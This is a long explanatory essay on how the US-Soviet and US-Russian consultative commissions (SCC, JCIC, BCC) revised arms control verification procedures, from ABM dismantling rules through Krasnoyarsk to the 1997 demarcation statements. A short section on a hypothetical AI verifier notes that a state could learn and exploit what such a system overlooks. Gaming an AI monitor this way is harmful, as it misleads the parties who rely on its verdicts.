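# Bilateral Consultative Commissions and Changes to Verification Procedures, from the ABM Treaty to an AI Verifier

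## What a consultative commission does and how a treaty lets it change procedures

A consultative commission is a standing body in which delegations from the parties to a treaty decide by consensus how to carry it out. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, set one up under each of their main treaties on strategic nuclear weapons. The work is mostly routine, such as agreeing how to measure a missile stage or which seals inspectors may put on a box of instruments.

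Commissions exist because negotiators write verification procedures (the rules for inspections, measurements, notifications and data exchanges) before anyone has tried them, and because equipment, sites and weapons later change in ways the text doesn't cover. The need for a new procedure can arise soon after a treaty takes effect. New START, the most recent of these treaties, required each side to demonstrate the equipment for playing back telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The two sides held the first demonstrations and then, a year and two days after the treaty took effect, signed the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), which set a procedure for all later ones. They had signed six more agreements by April 2017. Without a commission, they would have had to ratify each of those changes or leave it for the next treaty.

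### Three treaties and their commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on May 26, 1972, and it entered into force that October. It restricted defenses against long-range ballistic missiles. Each side could at first defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one area, according to *ABM Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit. The treaty provided for no inspections, and each side monitored the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites. Article XIII called for a Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which the two governments set up by a memorandum in December 1972. The treaty ended in June 2002, when the United States withdrew.

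START, which George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on July 31, 1991, covered offensive weapons: intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), heavy bombers and the warheads attributed to them. It let the parties inspect each other's bases, which required far more procedures. Its commission was the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC). After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine took its place in the treaty, so the JCIC had five members. START expired on December 5, 2009.

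Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on April 8, 2010, and it entered into force on February 5, 2011. The treaty text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Article XII created the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC). The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

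### Two delegations in Geneva

The three commissions had much the same form. The SCC's founding memorandum and its 1973 regulations, both reproduced with the text of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), provided for a commissioner and a deputy from each government, and any staff and experts they needed. The commissioners took turns presiding. They met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either could call an extra session or raise any matter within the commission's competence. The later commissions were also based in Geneva. The official US *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the BCC as "closely modeled" on the JCIC. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US-Russian Panel Convenes to Discuss New START Implementation* reported that the BCC's first session ran for 12 days.

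None of these bodies could impose a decision on a party. The rules of the SCC and the JCIC provide for no voting and no outside arbiter, so both delegations had to agree to any decision, even on urgent complaints. Under the State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a party worried about a violation could demand a special session and propose a visit to the suspect site. The other party had to answer within seven days, but it could answer with a different proposal, and the visit took place only if both agreed to it.

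When the two sides fail to agree on a change, the existing text normally stays in force. START's drafters sometimes added a default rule for a case they could foresee but not yet resolve. For many new missile types, the treaty set a minimum number of warheads to count against the limits, calculated from 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight, roughly the payload it can lift. (The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *START I Treaty* gives the formula.) If a missile had a front section of a fundamentally new design, the JCIC had to agree whether that rule applied. Until it did, the parties would count the largest number of reentry vehicles with which either side had flight-tested that type, so the missile would be counted even if the JCIC deadlocked (treaty text from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS).

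Proceedings were confidential in all three commissions, but the rules on publishing results changed. The SCC could not publish any of its proceedings without the express consent of both commissioners. Agreements it concluded between 1974 and 1985 stayed classified until the two governments accepted an American proposal, first made in August 1991, to release five of them. Under START, the JCIC's discussions stayed closed, but documents recording its agreements were open unless the commission decided otherwise. New START kept that arrangement. Confidentiality presumably made it easier for delegations to talk about weapons and to retreat from a position. It also means outsiders can usually read what a commission agreed but not what it rejected or how long the discussions took.

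### From considering to agreeing

The first and last commissions differ more in their written powers than in their form. The table compares the main items of Article XIII of the ABM Treaty with the BCC's powers under Article XV of New START and Part Six of its Protocol.

| Subject | SCC (1972) | BCC (2010) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Consider questions and ambiguous situations | Resolve questions |
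| New developments | Consider changes in the strategic situation that bear on the treaty | Resolve how the treaty applies to a new kind of strategic offensive arm |
| Exchange of information | Provide information voluntarily; consider unintended interference with national technical means | Discuss the exchange of telemetry every year |
| Procedures | Agree on procedures and dates for dismantling ABM systems | Agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's viability and effectiveness |
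| Treaty text | Consider proposals for amendments | Agree on changes to the Protocol and its annexes, within limits |

Five of the seven items in Article XIII begin with "consider", and only one, on dismantling, begins with "agree upon". This wording reflects the treaty's lack of inspections, which left few procedures to revise, as much as any caution about the commission. The dismantling procedures of July 1974 later gave the SCC a power of revision, in a clause allowing it to amend them "as it deems appropriate".

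START made such clauses a regular part of the design. The parties agreed to use the commission, rather than the amendment procedure, for changes to the JCIC's own protocol that did not affect substantive rights or obligations. New START put nearly the same sentence into the treaty itself, as the second paragraph of Article XV, and applied it to the entire Protocol. This gave the BCC broad authority, because the Protocol's ten parts and three annexes hold almost all the working detail of verification. The BCC could "resolve" a question only if both delegations agreed on the answer, since it had no power to adjudicate.

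### The ladder of instruments

A commission can record agreement in several ways, with increasing legal weight.

The most informal device is the coordinated plenary statement. The delegations agree on wording beforehand and each reads it out at a plenary meeting, so that the record contains matching statements. The SCC did something close to this in 1978, when the two commissioners read identical statements at the signing of a text on air defense radars at test ranges. Those statements formed part of the signed agreement, so the device could carry more weight than its informality suggests.

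A joint statement is a numbered text that records a shared understanding of how to apply a provision. Many cover administrative matters. One in the State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements* prescribes the preamble and final article for commission agreements that some of the five parties had not signed. The Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) also recorded decisions when the treaty required a periodic choice. For 2012, it decided that each side would hand over telemetry from one launch.

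A commission agreement is a signed, numbered and binding text. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), the two commissioners signed each agreement, which took effect that day and lasted as long as the treaty. The JCIC, with five members, needed more elaborate rules on consent. The BCC made its agreements by two legal routes. It adopted Agreements 3, 4 and 5 under its power to adopt "additional measures", and these add something alongside the existing text, such as a right to use tamper detection equipment. It adopted Agreements 6 and 7 under the second paragraph of Article XV, and these rewrite the text itself. Agreement 6, of October 2015, makes a very small change. It replaces one sentence of the Protocol to extend the deadline for the yearly discussion of telemetry from the first 65 days of the year to the first 120.

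The highest level of change is an amendment, which changes the substance of the treaty and enters into force only by the same procedure as the treaty itself. For the United States, that requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26 after more than 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), and both houses of the Russian parliament then approved it.

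Commissions can also negotiate agreements that need ratification, but they cannot bring them into force. In September 1997 the SCC produced such agreements on missile defense. According to the US *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian Duma in 2000 made the START II treaty's entry into force conditional on American ratification of those agreements, and formal negotiations on further cuts never began.

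### Where a technical change ends

Whether a proposal needs two signatures in Geneva or a vote in two legislatures therefore depends on whether it affects substantive rights or obligations. The State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation explained this distinction in *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet dated August 11, while the Senate was considering New START. The BCC could agree on changes to the Protocol and its annexes that did not affect such rights or obligations, but could "in no way" make changes that did. The delegations might negotiate an amendment within the BCC, but it would then go to the Senate like any other.

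To show what counted as technical, the bureau listed three things the JCIC had agreed under START:

- procedures for additional confirmation of the dimensions of SLBM first stages
- notifications about rescheduled activities
- a provision for diplomats to meet and accompany inspectors and aircrew at points of entry, the airports where they arrive

It added that the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe allow technical changes in a similar way. The easy cases are therefore clear, but the fact sheet gives examples and no test, and some verification rules are not technical. Article XI of New START gives each party a *right* to inspect the other's bases. Changing the list of instruments an inspector carries does not affect that right, but abolishing a category of inspection presumably would, even though both are changes to "procedure"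 in the everyday sense.

Critics in Washington objected that a commission able to alter a treaty's substance would let a president bind the country without asking the Senate, which has a constitutional say over treaties. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, noted in *“New START” and Missile Defense* (2010) that changes to the Protocol would be as legally binding as amendments but would need no Senate vote. He also pointed out that because the BCC's powers are written in the Protocol, the commission could in principle redefine its own authority. Stephen Hadley, national security advisor under George W. Bush, wanted the Senate to bar the BCC from changing the Protocol at all.

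The commission cannot change the ban on substantive changes, because the ban is in the main treaty text, so the circularity is less alarming than it sounds. But the two delegations are still the first to judge what is substantive. Ford himself thought the record of earlier commissions pointed more toward paralysis than collusion.

The US Senate (2010) attached a consultation rule to its resolution of ratification instead of taking Hadley's advice. The president had to consult the two senior members of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before any BCC meeting on a proposal for additional measures, or on whether the treaty covered a new kind of weapon. The consultation had to address whether the proposal would amount to an amendment. The condition does not mention changes to the Protocol under Article XV, the route that Agreements 6 and 7 later took. The Senate also decided in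 advance that any new limit on missile defenses or long-range non-nuclear weapons would be an amendment, even if the BCC had agreed to it. If either side built a rail-mobile missile, the BCC could work out how the treaty applied, but an agreement creating rights or obligations that "differ significantly" from the existing ones on mobile launchers would go to the Senate.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, reviewed an earlier draft of these provisions in Lawfare's *New START, Missile Defense, Treaty Amendments* and called them "extraordinary, and in some respects unprecedented" restrictions on the president's power to interpret and execute an arms control treaty. The Senate seems to have handled the vague boundary by naming the subjects it cared about most and requiring discussion of the rest, without writing a general definition of "substantive".

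### What an AI verifier is

An AI verifier is an AI system that two or more states rely on to judge whether the parties are keeping an agreement. It might search satellite images for undeclared launchers or compare inspection data with what a state has declared. Like the procedures in a treaty protocol, it would be designed before anyone had used it in earnest, and it would need updating for similar reasons. States would build new weapons and facilities that it hadn't been trained on, and users would find errors. A party that studied the system for long enough might also learn what it overlooks. That would be worse than having outdated inspection equipment, because the party could exploit the flaw while the others still trusted the results.

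An update of this kind is hard to classify as either technical or substantive. When the BCC revised a list of radiation detectors, both delegations could compare the old and new entries and see what had changed. A retrained model may classify as a violation some activity that its predecessor passed, or the reverse, even though the treaty's text has not changed.

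## How the Standing Consultative Commission set procedures under the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty obliged each side to destroy any missile-defense launchers and radars above its limits, but left the two governments to agree on the procedures later. Working out those procedures was the SCC's first job and took a little over a year. Since neither side could send inspectors, the commission had to prescribe demolition work that a satellite could photograph.

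### Founding and working method

American and Soviet negotiators agreed in 1969, at the first session of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), that a permanent joint body would be useful, according to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976). A working group from the two SALT delegations drafted the commission's founding memorandum, which the governments signed on December 21, 1972. The memorandum made the commission responsible for three agreements: the ABM Treaty, the 1972 Interim Agreement limiting launchers for offensive missiles, and a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. The same group finished the commission's regulations in May 1973, and the commissioners brought them into force with a one-page protocol at their first official meeting, on May 30.

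The fullest account of the sessions comes from two American commissioners, Sidney Graybeal, who served from 1973 to 1976, and his successor, Robert Buchheim. They testified in a closed hearing on September 25, 1979, while the Senate was considering the SALT II treaty, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published a censored transcript that November in *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). At the start of each session, the two sides notified each other of what they had dismantled. They then held formal plenary meetings and smaller meetings of the commissioners and their deputies, while working groups did the drafting. The CIA's list of the first eight sessions shows that most lasted between five and eleven weeks. One in early 1975, evidently the special session the United States had requested to discuss compliance, lasted only 16 days.

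Neither commissioner had much freedom. An American interagency group prepared the options, and the president decided which questions to raise. The Soviet commissioner worked from directives written in Moscow, and Everard, in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, describes the commission as more a channel for messages than a negotiation for the Soviets. Small departures from routine caused suspicion. When Graybeal once asked the Soviets to host two meetings in a row because his usual room was unavailable, they wondered what he was up to, since the guest normally spoke first and he would be the guest twice.

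The minutes of the Standing Consultative Commission (1974) describe how the first negotiation ended on the night of June 18. The unresolved issue, which fell under the Interim Agreement, was where each side could scrap old missile submarines. At 10:30 p.m. the Soviet deputy commissioner, Victor Karpov, telephoned Graybeal to say that word had come from Moscow. At the Soviet mission half an hour later, Graybeal accepted the Soviet wording with two added words and stated for the record that the American Atlantic coast included the Gulf coast. The Soviet commissioner, G. I. Ustinov, then said he had instructions to initial everything so that the texts would be ready to sign at the coming Moscow summit. Staff compared the English and Russian versions until after 2 a.m., and the commissioners initialed two sets of procedures, one for offensive arms and one for ABM systems. They agreed to tell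 the press how long they had met but not at what hour. Henry Kissinger and Andrei Gromyko signed the documents on July 3, 1974.

### Demolition that a satellite could check

Under the protocol on offensive arms from that night, dismantling had to leave a launcher unusable, national technical means had to be able to detect any attempt to reactivate it, and reactivation could not be substantially quicker than building a new launcher. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Americans had asked for very rigorous rules because the Soviets were the ones dismantling launchers, and that they had obtained about 80 percent of what they wanted.

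The corresponding ABM text fits on a page. Its first part deals with launchers at test ranges, where the treaty allowed each side 15. For any launcher above that number, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Procedures Governing Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* required these steps:

1. If the launcher stood above ground, its owner removed it and the associated equipment, then broke up the whole part of the pad that held the mount and its reinforcements. If it was a silo, the owner dismantled or destroyed the surface structures and the headworks at the top of the shaft, and took out the launch rails.
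2. The owner finished this work within three months of starting it.
3. It could clear away the debris, but had to wait six months before covering the place with earth or filling the silo.
4. It reported completed work to the SCC twice a year, giving the position at the start of each regular session.

The three-month limit kept a launcher from standing partly dismantled indefinitely. The text gives no reason for the six-month wait. However, the commission met about every six months, so the other side would usually receive a notification while it could still photograph the site.

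The second part concerned Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where the United States had stopped building an ABM site that the treaty did not allow. Crews had to cut the metal reinforcing rods off the radar buildings. They also had to leave any building with partly built walls uncovered for six months, but they could bury bare foundations at once.

Both countries had finished the dismantling work before they signed the procedures. The Soviet Union dismantled several test launchers in 1972, and the United States finished its work at Malmstrom by May 1, 1974. Each later reported its work to the commission. The Soviet Union declared that it had followed the procedures, but American intelligence found that several launchers did not fully comply. The United States considered this strategically unimportant but raised it to make clear that it expected accurate reports. The Soviets questioned one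 aspect of the work at Malmstrom, and the Americans responded with before-and-after photographs.

### Adding a second set of procedures in 1976

The 1974 procedures covered surplus equipment but not replacement, which the treaty also permitted. A protocol to the treaty, signed on the same day in July 1974 as the procedures, let each side move its one remaining ABM deployment area once. The protocol's text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1977) leaves the details to procedures agreed in the SCC. The commissioners signed those procedures in Geneva on October 28, 1976, almost 28 months after the protocol.

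The Standing Consultative Commission revised the rules by adding to them. Its *Supplementary Protocol to the Protocol on Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction* (1976) made the new text a "second attachment" to the 1974 protocol and left the first unchanged. The commission could amend the new text too.

Replacing equipment created a counting problem because old and new items might exist side by side for months. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Procedures Governing Replacement, Dismantling or Destruction, and Notification Thereof, for ABM Systems* solved this by specifying, for each kind of equipment, a visible event at which a new item began to count against the treaty limit and another at which an old item stopped counting.

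| | Launchers | Radars |
|---|---|---|
| New item starts to count | Construction or assembly begins, apart from excavation | Work begins on the antenna, its structure or a separate pedestal |
| Old item stops counting | Everything above ground is gone; for a silo, the door is also gone and the headworks destroyed | Antenna covers and antennas are down, and the building is open where the antennas were |
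| Time allowed to finish dismantling | Three months | One year |
| What stays visible for six months | The launcher location or open silo shaft | The opened building and the debris |

An old launcher therefore stopped counting before its owner had finished destroying it. To prevent abuse, the owner had to remove the interceptor missiles and their warheads first, and could not start on the replacement until dismantling of the old launcher had begun. The rules for silos were stricter than in 1974 and required the owner to destroy the concrete to a depth of at least five meters. A party moving its whole deployment area could begin up to half of the permitted new launchers and radars before it had dismantled half of the old ones.

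The one-year limit applied only to the types of radar then in service, and nobody knew how long a future type would take to dismantle. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Section III, Paragraph 5 of the Procedures*, which accompanied the protocol, left the period for any new type to later agreement but capped it at one year. The commission could set a shorter period when it knew more, and the owner would not have unlimited time if the commission failed to agree.

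### Defining "tested in an ABM mode"

The treaty prohibited the parties from giving ordinary air defenses the ability to stop strategic missiles and from testing those defenses "in an ABM mode", but it did not define the phrase. On April 7, 1972, the United States had announced its own interpretation, under which a radar would count as tested in this way if, for example, it took measurements on a target vehicle during reentry. The statement exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation (measuring a test).

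In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, was tracking ballistic missiles descending toward an ABM test range. The Soviets might have been using it to measure their own tests or taking a first step toward turning the SA-5 into a missile defense. When the Americans raised the matter, the Soviets replied that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation. The United States had written a very similar exemption into its own statement, which Graybeal admitted "may have hurt us". The radar activity stopped soon afterward.

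A second ambiguity concerned where ABM systems could be tested. The treaty confined testing to current or additionally agreed ranges. In October 1975 the Soviets installed an ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula, which was not on a list of ranges that the Americans had given them in 1972. The Soviets had neither confirmed nor corrected the list, and they now said that a range with radar instrumentation had existed on Kamchatka when the treaty was signed.

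After discussions in 1977 and 1978, the commission dealt with both problems in one text, which FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Texts* dates to November 1, 1978. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement Regarding Certain Provisions of Articles II, IV, and VI* names two current ranges for each country, with Kamchatka among them. If either side set up another, it had to notify the SCC within 30 days of starting construction beyond excavation. The statement then says when each kind of equipment has been "tested in an ABM mode":

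- an interceptor missile, if an ABM radar has guided it against a strategic missile, whether or not it hit, or has guided it after launch from an ABM launcher
- a launcher, if it has launched an ABM interceptor
- a radar, if it has tracked and guided an interceptor, or has tracked a strategic missile while working with an ABM radar that was guiding one

A target missile counts as strategic if the relevant part of its flight resembles that of a strategic missile. The definition excludes early-warning radars, radars that track objects in space, and radars built and used only as test instruments. It also excludes a radar that is doing its normal work when a missile happens to pass, provided the radar is not acting as an ABM radar or together with one.

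These criteria depend on which equipment operated together, which the other side had some chance of observing, rather than on its purpose. They might not have covered the SA-5 radar if it had tracked missiles on its own, so the commission covered that case with a separate rule of conduct. Neither side would use air defense radars as test instruments to take measurements on strategic missiles at these ranges, or test air defense and ABM components there at the same time. The two governments could accept this rule without deciding whether the earlier Soviet activity had broken the treaty.

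The statement contains no numerical thresholds for a radar's power or a target's speed. Graybeal, who had left the commission by then, thought such numbers would be a mistake because the other side could design around them. The statement also leaves open how its definition applies to interceptors that need no radar guidance, which the commission would have to discuss if either side developed them. The rule on air defense radars also needed further work, and the commission signed a common understanding about it on June 6, 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported that it came out of that year's two-month spring session.

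### The compliance questions of the 1970s

In July 1979 the State Department published an account of every compliance question the two governments had raised under the 1972 agreements. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reprinted it with the testimony. It lists eight American questions and six Soviet ones. Besides the SA-5 radar, Kamchatka, the test launchers and Malmstrom, they were these:

| Raised by | Question | Reported outcome |
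|---|---|---|
| US | New silos at Soviet missile sites, identified in 1973 | The US accepted that they were launch-control posts and closed the matter in early 1977 |
| US | Increased concealment of weapons programs in 1974 | By early 1975 the practice no longer seemed to be spreading |
| US | Size of the SS-19 missile | The SALT II negotiators took it over |
| US | Late dismantling of 41 old ICBM launchers in 1976 | The Soviets admitted the delay and caught up |
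| US | A net over a test silo in 1977 | The Soviets denied any breach, then removed the net |
| USSR | Shelters over American Minuteman missile silos | The US reduced their size by almost half, then stopped using them in May 1979 |
| USSR | 177 disused Atlas and Titan I launchers | Discussion ceased in mid-1975; SALT II later exempted them |
| USSR | A radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | The US explained its purpose |
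| USSR | Press reports about SCC business | The US explained its need to inform the public |
| USSR | PAVE PAWS early-warning radars, raised in 1978 | The US supplied technical information, which the Soviets noted |

Graybeal considered only the Minuteman shelters a real and legitimate Soviet concern. Buchheim said the Soviets insisted on roughly equal numbers of topics, and would find something for the Americans to defend if Soviet activities were getting too much attention. The number of questions closed is therefore a poor measure of success, since some may have been raised to keep the numbers equal.

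### Testing the claim of success

Both commissioners told the senators that the SCC had worked well. But they had run it, and the State Department was writing while the administration sought approval for SALT II, so their judgment needs to be checked against the details.

Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, had argued in Reader's Digest that the Soviets were violating their treaties "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously". Graybeal replied that Laird had stretched the facts and that he knew of no Soviet violation of either 1972 agreement. He conceded one clear violation of the commission's own procedures, the 41 late launchers. These were offensive missile launchers with a four-month deadline under the Interim Agreement procedures, so the case is not direct evidence about ABM dismantling, but it does show how far the procedures bound the parties. Senator Edmund Muskie asked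 whether breaking a procedure meant to protect an agreement was not at least a technical breach of the agreement. The CIA's witness left that to the lawyers, while Graybeal said the procedures were as legally binding as any other international agreement.

The facts of that case also remain in dispute. According to the State Department, the Soviets met their promise to finish by June 1, 1976. The columnist Jack Anderson, citing intelligence findings, wrote that they had lied and did not finish until October. He also claimed that the Soviets had exceeded their limit on submarine missile launchers in 1975, which officials rebutted by explaining that 34 older launchers were already being dismantled. But the published transcript has deletions at several points in this discussion and does not establish when the Soviets finished.

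Senator Gordon Humphrey complained that new silos had appeared in 1970, but the United States did not ask about them until 1973 or close the matter until 1977. Everard answers that analysts had at first mistaken them for ordinary missile silos, and that the United States asked about further silos within months of their appearance in early 1973. This is a fair defense of the first three years but a weaker one of the rest. Graybeal testified that compliance issues first came before the SCC in early 1975, so any earlier query apparently went through another channel. The United States also waited nearly two years after the SS-19's first test to raise it, partly because intelligence analysts needed time to measure the missile and partly because officials in Washington disagreed about how to proceed. Much of the delay therefore arose before the commission had anything to discuss.

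Several outcomes also have more than one possible explanation. The SA-5 radar may have stopped tracking missiles because the Americans complained, or because the Soviets had collected the data they wanted. Secrecy made such doubts hard to answer. Muskie observed that the public heard specific accusations but only general assurances in reply, and was more inclined to believe the accusations.

The claim of success is stronger for the commission's work on procedures, which took up most of its time; Buchheim said compliance questions were only a small fraction of the discussions. In five years the SCC produced detailed rules on dismantling, replacement and testing, and it kept to subjects on which both governments wanted an answer. It could not create obligations that the treaty negotiators had failed to obtain. In 1972 the United States had tried to get a limit on the volume of new Soviet missiles,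 and issued a unilateral statement when Moscow refused. The SS-19 exceeded the size in that statement, but the Soviets had never accepted the statement, so the commission had no agreed rule to apply. The commission later faced harder disagreements over the Krasnoyarsk radar and over the line between defenses against shorter-range missiles and ABM systems.

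## Two disputes the Standing Consultative Commission could not settle as technical questions

In July 1983 the United States began questioning the Soviet Union about a very large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. Ten years later the United States asked Russia to agree on how capable defenses against shorter-range missiles could be before the ABM Treaty limited them. The SCC discussed both subjects at length, but foreign ministers and presidents made the important decisions.

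### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty restricted early-warning radars because a radar that can detect missiles at long range may also help direct a defense against them. Such radars take years to build, but a country that already had them in its interior could add interceptors fairly quickly. Article VI therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the periphery of a party's territory, facing outward. Agreed Statement F, which accompanied the treaty, also restricted large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. A party could build one in its ABM deployment area, at an ABM test range, or on the periphery for early warning. It could build one anywhere to track objects in space or to serve as national technical means of verification.

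The radar at Krasnoyarsk was more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast across Soviet territory, toward a border 4,600 kilometers away. These figures come from *National Security Decision Directive 313* (published in *Foreign Relations of the United States*), the instructions Ronald Reagan approved for the American delegation to the treaty's five-year review in 1988. By then American officials had raised the issue of the radar in the SCC and at every level up to the two countries' leaders.

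The Soviet side answered that the radar was only for tracking objects in space, which Agreed Statement F allowed at any location. That changed the subject of the argument. Satellites could establish where the radar was and which way it faced, but its purpose had to be inferred. The Americans had several reasons for rejecting the Soviet explanation:

- The radar's face was tilted to search the horizon, as an early-warning radar must.
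- It could not follow spacecraft from current Soviet launch sites as they entered orbit or landed.
- It would seldom see satellites in medium or high orbits, and other Soviet radars were better placed to track them.
- It closed a major gap in the Soviet network for detecting missiles.

The Soviets replied to the point about tilt by suggesting that the electrical axis of the beam would have a different elevation from the face of the radar. They also proposed sorting radars into types by their measurable characteristics. The SCC had done this sort of work in the 1970s, and the United States had itself offered to exchange such data. But in 1988 the US delegation said that such a comparison would give only ambiguous results, and that a radar had to be judged together with the other systems around it. This argument has some merit, since a radar's value to a missile defense does depend on its position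 and on what it can work with. But this approach also left the commission with no agreed measurement that could decide the case.

### What Washington demanded in 1988

The instructions in *Foreign Relations of the United States* left the delegation little room for discussion. It was to read out the main statements exactly as Washington had written them, avoid technical issues and any debate over the precise legal meaning of the treaty's articles, and keep the review to a week at most. It was also to argue that the review made the SCC's required second session of the year unnecessary.

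The central demand was that the Soviet Union demolish the transmitter and receiver buildings and blow up their foundations. Neither removing the equipment nor freezing construction, which had already slowed, would be enough. The SCC's 1976 procedures required much less dismantling before an old ABM radar stopped counting toward treaty limits.

Washington also ruled out trading Krasnoyarsk against the American early-warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain. The Soviets had complained that the United States was replacing old equipment at those sites with phased arrays, and had proposed linking the disputes. The United States argued that the treaty restricted only radars deployed "in the future", so either side could modernize a site that existed in 1972. The Soviets could reasonably dispute this, because it assumed that installing a new kind of radar at an old site was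 not "deployment". But the American reading could not excuse Krasnoyarsk, which was a new site in the interior.

If the Soviets refused to dismantle the radar, the delegation was to warn that the United States would consider declaring a material breach, which could justify a response under international law, and that no agreement on strategic offensive arms or space defenses was possible while the radar stood. If the Soviets agreed, the United States would help resolve as many other compliance questions as possible, perhaps at an autumn session of the SCC. The United States was now offering the commission's routine work in return for a political concession. Even a Soviet proposal to write procedures for dismantling radars at test ranges, which was very similar to the SCC's first task, had to wait.

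The dispute over Gomel, in Soviet Belarus, also had to wait for a solution. The Soviets had moved parts of two ABM radars there from the Sary Shagan test range, and American officials had visited the site in December 1987. In this case the United States could rely on the SCC's 1978 statement on testing, which barred deploying a radar type "tested in an ABM mode" outside permitted ABM areas and test ranges, whatever its function. The United States argued that building a pedestal for one of the radars had started a deployment, and wanted the parts cut up or crushed. The agreed definition made the accusation more precise, but the Soviets still had to agree to destroy the equipment.

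In September 1989, Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told Secretary of State James Baker that the Soviet government would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar completely. The next month, more than six years after the Americans first raised the issue, he told the Supreme Soviet that the radar violated the treaty. His admission suggests that the commission had needed a Soviet decision to give up an expensive installation, rather than more technical information. Its members had no authority to make that decision.

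### Where theater defense ends

The treaty banned giving other defenses the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles" but did not define that term. In 1972 both sides took it to mean the missiles covered by the Interim Agreement, signed on the same day, which included the SS-N-5, a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometers. By the 1990s both countries had retired missiles of that kind, but China had a land-based missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometers. If 1,400 kilometers was still enough to make a missile strategic, the treaty would limit any defense capable of stopping the CSS-2. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) identifies this as the central problem for the United States, which was developing advanced theater missile defenses after Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Gulf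 War.

The Clinton administration opened talks in the SCC in November 1993 by proposing that an interceptor count as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometers per second. The CSS-2 reportedly peaked at about that speed, and modern strategic missiles at 7 kilometers per second or more.

Russia wanted much stricter limits. It feared that the United States would place its theater defenses where they could intercept Russian strategic missiles, and it did not think the absence of a test proved the defenses incapable of doing so. It proposed limiting targets to a speed of 3 kilometers per second and a range of 3,500 kilometers, and interceptors to a speed of 3 kilometers per second. It also wanted restrictions on the power of radars and on the number and location of deployed systems.

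The limit on interceptor speed would have affected American programs very unevenly. The Army's Theater High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) reportedly flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second and would have met the limit, while two designs for a Navy system had speeds between 4 and 4.8. During 1994 the United States offered to accept the limit for land-based interceptors and some naval ones if it could test faster naval interceptors up to six times a year. The two sides still could not agree. The SCC then postponed its talks for the first half of 1995, when the new Republican majority in Congress was demanding that Clinton suspend them.

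In May 1995 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin began to settle the matter themselves, agreeing that theater defenses must not pose a "realistic threat" to the other side's strategic forces. In June the United States proposed that 3 kilometers per second should separate slower interceptors from faster ones and no longer serve as a limit. By November the two countries had a framework for slower systems. The official notice *Standing Consultative Commission Session Ends* (1996) reported preliminary agreement on a text in June 1996. Until the parties agreed on rules for faster systems, each would decide for itself whether its own complied with the treaty. This suited the United States, which had more of them under development.

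The SCC had four texts ready to sign in October 1996, but Russia canceled the ceremony at the last minute and said it would not sign the one on slower systems until there was an agreement on faster ones. Foreign Minister Yevgeny Primakov had asked for bans on space-based interceptors and sensors and on tests against targets with multiple warheads. In March 1997, Clinton and Yeltsin settled the main terms in Helsinki (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). They agreed to ban space-based interceptors but put no limit on sensors or on the speed of other interceptors. The commission completed a text based on these terms on August 21, according to *SCC Parties Clear Final Hurdle For ABM-TMD 'Demarcation' Accords* (Cerniello, 1997).

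### The texts of September 1997

The parties signed the package in New York on September 26, 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers slower interceptors, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones.

| | First Agreed Statement | Second Agreed Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor speed | Up to 3 km/s | Above 3 km/s |
| Maximum target speed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
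| Maximum target range in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Legal result | The system is deemed outside the ABM limits | Each party judges its own system under the treaty and the 1978 statement on testing |
| Space-based interceptors | Not covered | Banned |

Much of the drafting closed loopholes in the numerical limits. A missile tested even once against a ballistic target would count as an interceptor in every launch. The parties were to measure speed relative to the Earth, and all space-based interceptors would count as faster than 3 kilometers per second, so none could fall into the more lenient category.

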